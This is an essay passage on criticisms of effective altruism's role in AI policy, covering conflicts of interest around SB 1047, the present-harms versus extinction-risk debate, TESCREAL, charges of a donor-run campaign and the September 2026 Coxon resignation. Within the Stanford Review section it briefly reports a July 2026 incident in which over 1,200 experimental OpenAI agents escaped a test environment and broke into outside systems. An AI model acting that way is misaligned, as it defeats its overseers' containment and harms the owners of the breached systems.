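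On 2 July 2024 Hendrycks testified for the bill before a state legislative committee. Gray Swan launched publicly about two weeks later with Shade, a product for finding weaknesses in AI models. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors, and Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create.

Hendrycks answered that the bill's audits, like an accounting firm's, would check whether a company had done what it said it did, not whether its safety tests were any good. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires replied that an accountant needs figures to check, and that a developer would likewise have to test its models, perhaps with a tool like Shade, before an auditor could confirm that it had done so. Gray Swan could therefore gain from the bill even if it carried out no audits.

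Pirate Wires had the stronger argument. As a co-founder of Gray Swan, Hendrycks could have an interest in the bill even if it didn't mention the company's services, because any law that makes AI companies spend more on safety helps firms that sell safety tools. It is unclear how much the bill would have helped Gray Swan, and nothing suggests that Hendrycks supported it for the money, since he had been warning about AI for years before the company existed. But he had an actual conflict of interest, because he advised lawmakers to pass the bill while holding a stake in a company that could gain from it. For part of that time, the company had not been publicly announced.

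Soon afterwards, on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company added that it took no position on the bill and would not design its products to meet the audit requirements. In *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. That figure can only be rough because the company was private and had just launched, but even a fraction of it would have been a lot to give up for a bill that might fail.

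Hendrycks kept other ties to industry. He advised Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year and later the data company Scale AI for $12 a year, with no equity in either, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024). The pay was negligible, and Hendrycks himself joked that Scale paid him 12 times as much as xAI. An adviser can still become loyal to a company or want to keep its founder's ear, but these roles were public, so people could take them into account.

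The bill's opponents had conflicts of interest as well. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued against it in Fortune, and Nancy Pelosi cited her in opposing the bill. Alexander quotes a report that neither Fortune nor the politicians who relied on Li mentioned her billion-dollar AI company, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. By the standard applied to Hendrycks, Li had an actual conflict too. Her article had a larger audience than his testimony, and she did not give up her company.

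### What disclosure, recusal and pooled funding would change

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it would help most with the fellows. Congress could require every office to publish the names of its outside fellows, who pays them and which bills they work on. Non-profits that place people in government could also name the donors behind anonymous accounts. Reporters would no longer have to piece the network together from tax filings that appear a year or two late. Disclosure did not resolve the conflict in the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed the important facts at the time, but a reader who learns that the head of a foundation lives with two of the grantee's researchers still can't tell whether the grant was too big.

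Recusal works when the conflict is narrow. Karnofsky could have left the decision on OpenAI to colleagues who did not live with its staff, although they would still have worked for him. Christiano could stay out of tests on Anthropic's models and still do the rest of his job. Recusal works badly for a fellow whose sponsor cares about AI policy in general, because a fellow who stood aside from everything that interested Open Philanthropy would have nothing to do. Selling an investment, as Hendrycks did, is better than recusal when the conflict involves someone's main work. Conflicts that come from friendships and marriages can't be resolved this way, so they need recusal or someone else to make the decision.

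Under pooled funding, donors pay into a common fund and have no say over which fellow their money supports. This would weaken the link between a donor and a particular Senate office, and no single donor could threaten to close the programme. But it works only if donors have different interests. Five companies backed the AAAS fellows, and all five had an interest in how Congress regulated AI. Horizon already has 11 recorded grantmakers, according to Grantable, but one of them supplied 39% of the money. Capping each donor's share at, say, 15% would force Horizon either to find many more supporters or to shrink.

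Congress could also pay for its own experts, as it did through the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed that office in 1995. A mid-level Horizon fellow costs roughly $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, so a class of 35 would cost Congress a little over $5 million a year, before training. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellowships "are not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needed the expertise permanently in-house. Publicly paid staff would still come from a small field and might hope to return to it, so they would also need rules on investments and recusal.

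## The criticism that the movement draws attention from present harms

Many AI ethics researchers and writers on the left think effective altruism has steered the whole debate about AI towards the wrong problem. In their view, people whom AI systems already harm get less help because politicians, donors and researchers are worrying about human extinction. This criticism can apply even to advisers with no financial interest in AI. Some critics add that the fear of extinction comes from a bad ideology. That is a separate claim, because an ideology's merits don't determine whether it distracts people from present harms.

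### The case for putting present harms first

This criticism predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had no part in, after facial recognition software matched her to the suspect.

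Writing in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list harms from AI that include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They call these the real threat, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry, thinks the focus on the future suits executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman because it lets them avoid answering for products already on sale. The institute's *Sam Altman Sells Superintelligent Sunshine as Protestors Call for AGI Pause* reproduces her remark that they "position accountability right out into the future".

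Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objects to the focus on speculative harms partly because it takes for granted that AI works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, argues that policy debates too often make this assumption, when many AI products fail at the task they are sold for. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for example, missed two-thirds of cases when University of Michigan researchers checked it in 2021. Raji attended the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's forums on AI in September 2023 and afterwards argued in *The Atlantic* that AI's present mattered more than its imagined future. The models of 2026 are far more capable than those she was writing about, so broken products are now weaker evidence against forecasts of powerful AI, but they are still a good reason to test a product before a hospital or police force relies on it.

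### AlgorithmWatch's objection to the arithmetic

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a more philosophical version of this criticism in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, but they object to longtermists' expected-value calculations, in which extinction outweighs any present harm. These calculations also leave no place for rights, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would bring a large benefit.

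Loi and colleagues also argue that the probabilities are less reliable than they look. Tossing a coin many times reveals its odds, but a survey of AI researchers about extinction collects only personal judgements. Longtermists may also overlook dangers that are harder to model. For instance, human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues admit that empirical research would be needed to show how common this bias is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, so a consistent longtermist might fund work on present harms.

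The objection is strong against people who judge everything by its effect on the far future, but people can be concerned about AI without holding that view. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the idea that all AI safety practitioners are committed to strong longtermism as an oversimplified narrative.

AlgorithmWatch's charge of technological determinism applies to fewer people than its paper suggests. Altman's confidence that OpenAI knows how to build artificial general intelligence is a fair example of treating the technology as inevitable. But the paper also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's article calling for AI development to be shut down, and that call assumes development can be stopped.

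### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In 2024 she and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper that traced companies' desire to build artificial general intelligence to seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds |
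| Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | AI will soon improve itself very fast, and people should bring this about safely |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space |
| Rationalism | The programme of the LessWrong community for reasoning better |
| Effective altruism | People should put money and work where they do the most good |
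| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL ideologies grew out of transhumanism, which itself grew out of the eugenics movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose to improve themselves and the state no longer forces them. They believe that eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive among the people building general AI. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the result is systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

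Some of this history is accurate. Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten the singularity, and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. But an argument's bad origins do not make it wrong. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in software. An idea's history is more useful as a hint about where to look for blind spots, for example in whose lives people have in mind when they talk about humanity's potential.

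The fear of losing control of AI also has roots outside effective altruism. *Contesting AI Safety* (Victor Zhenyi Wang, 2024) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In 1960, half a century before effective altruism, Wiener warned that "the catastrophe" of machines' dominance came nearer as they became more capable.

A second difficulty is that the acronym puts people who disagree about AI under one label. Effective accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible, Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, and many effective altruists mainly give to malaria charities. Torres, quoted by DAIR, answers that accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future are "more or less identical". That may be true of the far future, since many in both groups hope for digital minds and settlements in space, but the two groups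 would give a legislator opposite advice on whether to allow the next model.

The paper's practical recommendation does not depend on this history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that does everything. Engineers can use X-rays to test a program that reads them, but they cannot list everything people will ask a general system to do. Holden Karnofsky made a somewhat similar argument in 2012 for building AI tools rather than agents.

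### The argument that the movement justifies great wealth

In autumn 2026 Anthropic's stock market listing revived an older complaint about how the rich justify their wealth. If a fortune will one day save lives, or even humanity, then making it looks like a good deed and taxing it looks like a harm. Gyauch-Lewis argues that this is why Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement. Bunk's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* compares effective altruists to Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller, who also insisted that their giving was more scientific than other people's.

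*How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) applies the argument to Anthropic, whose co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Scharpf notes that the company has itself warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks, and says that a promise to give away billions later does not excuse acting recklessly now. A founder with $10 billion who keeps such a pledge has $2 billion left and decides where the other $8 billion goes. Critics on the left object to both, because they think voters should have a say in how society uses so much money.

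This is a serious argument about who should hold power, but it has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, since a founder could build the same unsafe model whether greedy or generous. It is also hard to show that the philosophy made anyone keep more money than they otherwise would have. Scharpf's complaint about credit is better supported. Development economists were running randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before the movement had a name, and the movement's early charity evaluators relied heavily on their results.

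The movement's spending gives the distraction claim some support, though perhaps not the kind AI ethics researchers have in mind. Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million, or 18%, went to global health and development. Zachary Robinson has said that global health has for many years received much more than AI. That can still be true of the whole movement over a longer period, but Coefficient Giving, its largest AI funder, now gives more to AI safety than to global health.

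If that funder had not spent the $490 million on these risks, its record suggests that it would have given much of the money to work on malaria or farm animal welfare and little to studies of biased software. Singer's figures imply a cost of roughly $4,100 per life saved, so the $490 million could have saved about 120,000 people if charities could have used it all without their costs rising. People in poor countries therefore have a stronger claim than AI ethics researchers to have lost money to AI safety.

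### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophic risk draws the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

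Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of reading about catastrophe, compared with reading nothing. The third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, repeated questions from the first two.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
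| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the verdicts in the table account for this. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment suggested distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger experiment. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

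This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss bias or job losses, though years of such headlines might have a different effect. But we cannot infer from the experiments how legislators divide their hours or how officials divide a budget. A respondent can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a committee that spends a day on bioweapons cannot spend that day on facial recognition. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, went too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

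The actions of legislators and governments provide evidence for both sides. The critics' best example is Britain, which built its 2023 summit and its new institute around frontier AI. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected at the time of the summit, asking whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* claims that political energy in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere is concentrated on speculative future systems. But the EU's AI Act mostly regulates present uses of AI, including facial recognition, and Biden's executive order covered discrimination and workers' rights. Of the nine forums Schumer held in 2023, one was mainly about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. A proper test would compare hearings, bills and staff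 time before and after extinction became a political topic, but it would still require an estimate of what legislators would otherwise have done.

Campaigners who want public support have little reason to talk only about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children did best.

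### How separate the two research communities are

Researchers can also neglect a problem because they never meet anyone who works on it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from about 102,000 at 12 AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, and mapped who had written papers together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

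The gap is real, but the headline number makes it look wider than it is. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, although a single keyword from the other field could put an author in that group. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. The figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled at random, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a split between safety and ethics.

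The sample contained 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety had not crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences. However, two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, and the count leaves out the preprints and blog posts where much safety research appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. They found seven similar categories of risk in the two fields, including unexplained decisions, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The wording of the abstracts has grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts. The researchers warn that AI writing tools may explain some of this change by making everyone's prose more similar. One of them sorted all 3,550 papers alone, so the categories depend on one person's judgement.

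Some remedies could help with both present harms and the risks that concern safety researchers. If a bank uses a model to refuse loans, a rejected applicant wants to know the reason, and a safety researcher wants to know whether the model is pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. Both need ways to see why the model produced a particular answer, and both would gain from independent audits and a duty to report serious failures. Other remedies help only one side. Testing a chatbot for knowledge of bioweapons would not have prevented Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. Victor Zhenyi Wang points out that a model could count as safe under California's SB 1047, which was about mass casualties and huge financial losses, and still fail the Biden White House's 2022 principles on discrimination.

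## The criticism that AI risk is a manufactured political campaign

Many investors, advocates of faster AI development and Trump administration officials think the worry about AI risk is manufactured, whereas AI ethics researchers think politicians are worrying about the wrong dangers. The first group says a few donors linked to effective altruism pay for research, journalism, advocacy and lobbying, so that one opinion seems to come from many independent sources. They also say the resulting rules would slow the United States in its race with China and protect the largest AI companies from competition, though the claim about competition needs separate evidence.

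### From Andreessen to Sacks

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made most of this case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's theory about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they made money from illegal alcohol. Andreessen wrote that the Baptists in the AI debate were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. He thought some of the Baptists were also bootleggers, since AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed existential risk alongside sustainability and "trust and safety" as names for a long campaign to demoralise people about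 technology.

Journalists and politicians also made such accusations. After Paul Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked his job to Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND and to RAND's part in President Biden's executive order. Vice-President JD Vance then took up Andreessen's point about competition. In Paris in February 2025, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

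By November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a network he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. The sum is plausible as a total for AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) had given about $330 million to AI safety by 2023 and spent most of another $490 million on it in 2025, and these figures leave out 2024 and every other donor. But much of the money paid for technical research, and $30 million of it went to OpenAI. Sacks's total does not separate spending on persuasion from spending on research, so it does not measure the size of a campaign.

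The criticism is strongest as an argument that advisers who share a donor provide less evidence than they appear to. Suppose a Senate aide is 50–50 on whether a bill is needed, and five advisers, who are each right about such questions 70% of the time, all say that it is. If they reached their views separately, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five are repeating one donor's opinion, the odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, the same as for a single adviser. Real grantees fall somewhere in between, because they think for themselves but a donor tends to pick people who already agree with it. An aide who hears from a think tank, a congressional fellow and a reporter, and does not know that Open Philanthropy helped to pay all of them, could easily become far too confident, even if nobody lied.

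Some critics also suspect a hidden agenda. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that the movement attracted people with evidence-based charity for the global poor and then moved them on to AI doom. The article names Nick Beckstead as one of the four people who launched the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The next year, Beckstead finished a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future. The movement's interest in the far future was therefore present in published work from the start, although people who joined to fund malaria nets might well not have read it.

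### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. In seven posts on X explaining his resignation, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself. The posts had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

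More than twenty members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy-op", according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American essay. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts used the same word. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), they linked the alarm to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. But on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk himself then made similar calls.

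The administration responded at the start of the next week. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, according to Nolan and Forlini. Hegseth was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year.

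Trump had already called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. On Monday 14 September he wrote six posts about AI, calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and comparing fears of an AI takeover to the investigation of his links with Russia. He also attacked a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and called its members traitors, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). The same day Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a call from Trump during a live interview at a technology conference. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not take over.

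Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, quotes a post in which Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Companies do sometimes ask for regulation. Philip Morris backed federal control of tobacco in 2009, and smaller rivals complained that the law would protect Marlboro's lead. Andreessen and Vance likewise argue that big AI companies want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. That argument works only if the rules would help the big companies, whereas Trump assumed the rules would ruin them, so critics cannot use both arguments against the same rule.

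A memo attacking effective altruism began circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Its author wrote that the movement put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built its network, under the phrase "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not link any of them to Amodei.

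News organisations disagree about who wrote the memo. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, reported in Axios that a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it. The news agency AFP, in an article that eNCA published in November, called it "a White House memo". The authorship matters because a memo by officials would be close to a government position, whereas one by an outsider would be campaign material that some officials passed around. The Axios version is more likely to be right because Axios gave a specific account of the authorship, while AFP used only a passing phrase.

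The lines about foreigners and shrimp caricature real views. Effective altruists count a stranger abroad as equal to a fellow citizen, and some fund work on shrimp welfare. But counting a group's interests does not mean putting them first, and effective altruists disagree among themselves about the far future. These views have no bearing on whether AI systems are dangerous.

A second hostile document appeared on 27 September, hours before Amodei had dinner with Trump. Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*, reported that Amodei's opponents were sending the White House a brief written for Trump to read, partly in the style of his posts. It accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump". Nobody has established who wrote it. Earlier that day, Trump had summed up his position on AI as "Let's go and let's win", according to Constantin (2026),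 in *Let’s go and let’s win*.

### The dispute over Coxon's resignation

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel looked into Coxon's past and concluded that he was a long-standing believer who had deliberately chosen when to act. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build general AI and was once research director at the Singularity Institute, so he knows this circle and has a stake in the argument. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) notes that Coxon was a 2021 fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly taken money from two of the movement's funds. Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship the next year from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates non-profits.

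Goertzel admits that he could not confirm the scholarship from public records, and he calls the exact figure "online gossip". Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that one of the movement's donors helped Coxon four years before he resigned. Goertzel also says that Coxon followed 80,000 Hours' advice to take a job at an AI company and change it from within. Coxon may have done so, but thousands of people have read that advice, and it doesn't cover when to resign. The claim that Coxon's network planned the announcement is based on the announcement's timing and success, but he could have achieved both on his own.

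Money is unlikely to have been Coxon's motive. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock was due to vest (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). It would have vested in November, the month Anthropic went public. Giving it up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he acted alone, since a committed campaigner might make the same sacrifice. Goertzel himself thinks the fear was sincere.

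His research does correct the popular story that a programmer looked at his work and became frightened. If Coxon already feared AI in 2021, his fear in 2026 is weaker evidence about what he saw at the companies. Coxon's testimony that people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone is more useful, because his colleagues could confirm or deny it. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) describes many messages inside the company after he resigned. Hubinger backed him in public, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

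These confirmations are not fully independent either, because Hubinger had worked at MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, before he joined Anthropic. The programmer Ian Duncan bases a different criticism on such ties in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). He accepts that Coxon may be sincere, but objects that AI companies' assessors and the people they assess belong to one small circle of friends and partners. He wants compulsory declarations of interests, outside replication of safety results and external oversight. All three would be useful whether or not anyone planned the resignation.

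### The Stanford Review's investigation

Justin Wang published the most detailed version of the charge on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Peter Thiel co-founded the paper, and Sacks once edited it. Wang argues that effective altruists had already planned a campaign for a government slowdown and used three events to promote it: a security incident in July, an open letter that followed and Coxon's resignation.

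The July incident was real. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had worked together to escape a closed test environment and break into outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the incident, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his own bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow down the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter "organizational support", a phrase Wang quotes.

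He then traces the two non-profits to the movement through the careers and donations of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, and through Encode's funders.

| Link in Wang's account | What the records add |
|---|---|
| Lieu and Obernolte took donations from Anthropic | Companies may not give to federal candidates. The rankings Wang cites combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee |
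| Hedley has used the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at its conference in 2016 | Both are on the forum itself |
| Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which got $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | The fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025 |
| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute | The institute discloses that Coefficient Giving provides most of its money |
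| Adler worked at an institute founded by "fellow effective altruist" Jason Crawford | Crawford is a leader of a different movement, progress studies |
| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | The money went from Adler to the committee |
| Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Encode names the fund among its supporters |

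Hedley's long connection with the movement is well documented, but the connection Wang draws to Crawford is wrong, or at best misleading. Crawford's camp is progress studies, which is about how to speed up technological and economic growth, and in 2021 he asked on the effective altruism forum where exactly the two camps disagreed. Wang also doesn't mention that Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years and has publicly criticised the company since he left, which is a simpler explanation for his interest.

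Encode has ties to both AI ethics and AI safety. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. That is a standard AI ethics cause. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, later became Encode's general counsel. His move is better evidence of a connection between advocacy groups than a shared donor is, because he took his experience and contacts with him.

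The donations are weak evidence of why Lieu and Obernolte acted. Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte a master's in artificial intelligence, and both were working on AI law before the incident. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so some of the text was probably ready beforehand. Legislators often keep drafts until an event draws attention to the issue.

Wang's word "premeditated" is accurate in one sense. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 9 July, twelve days before OpenAI's disclosure, a group of researchers publicly called for a "verified slowdown" under a deal between the major powers. People who wanted a slowdown therefore had a proposal ready when the incident gave them an opportunity, as rail safety campaigners do when a train crashes. But the proposal was public, and its supporters did not cause the incident.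 OpenAI's own agents broke into the other company's systems, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a story that made it look careless.

Three parts of the charge are documented: a few donors support many of the groups, the same people move between them, and two non-profits helped to organise the letter. Wang and Goertzel infer that somebody coordinated the donors, the letter, the bills and the resignation. The table lists no message, contract or payment in which a donor asked for the letter or set its date. The number of signatures also makes a purely internal operation unlikely. The movement has only a few thousand committed members, in every kind of job, so the 1,300 signatories from AI companies alone probably included many people outside it.

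### Normal advocacy, outside voices and the critics' interests

Most American political causes have a few large donors. The Olin Foundation spent decades funding conservative legal scholars and the Federalist Society to change how judges interpret the law, and Michael Bloomberg pays for much of the campaign for gun control. Few people would say that either cause is fake because one donor supports several of its organisations. But the comparison does not solve the Senate aide's problem, because it would be just as wrong to count five Bloomberg grantees as five separate opinions on guns. The aide needs to know who funds whom. The Washington Examiner and other critical outlets have done useful work tracing this funding, whatever one thinks of their conclusions.

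Defenders can also point to people the movement does not pay. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could warn about AI freely. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "unprecedented risks", and Microsoft published a code under which AI should not exceed human control. By the arithmetic above, a few such people should count for more than another dozen grantees if they reached their views independently. Türk and Microsoft may not have, since they spoke after Coxon and Amodei had raised the alarm. China's minister of state security also warned about AI that week, but he worried that foreign powers would use it against China.

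The movement's money is a less plausible explanation for concern about AI among Trump administration officials. They began 2025 thinking that fears about AI were greatly exaggerated, and they had political reasons not to change their minds. Platformer, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reported that the abilities of a new frontier model later had some of them reconsidering.

The critics also have financial interests in AI. Andreessen argued in 2023 that a salary makes a safety researcher's warnings suspect, but his own firm invests in AI start-ups, so the same reasoning would make his reassurances suspect. Huang sells chips, and a slowdown would reduce demand for them. A Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" had money in an AI company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and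 technology figures allied with Trump have attacked AI safety advocates as "doomers". The newspaper also reports that two of those advocates' biggest donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic.

Some of the clearest signs of an organised message that September came from the movement's opponents. The administration ran a meme campaign, which Gold described, and the memo and the brief against Amodei followed.

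## The criticism that the movement is too close to AI companies to restrain them

Trump administration officials attack effective altruism for trying to slow AI down, but some of the people who most want to slow it down say the movement will never back a measure that would stop the leading AI companies. They argue that this is because the movement helped to start and staff those companies, and its donors and charities now depend on wealth that rises with the companies' value. In their view, effective altruists willingly fund safety tests and alignment research because a company can accept both and keep growing.

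Williams made this case in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, and called on "humanists" to take the lead instead. The essay complains that the movement is too close to the companies, through money and friendships, and that its beliefs make it too open to handing the future to AI. These complaints need different evidence, because the one about beliefs would be no stronger or weaker if every effective altruist sold their shares.

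### Early investors in Anthropic

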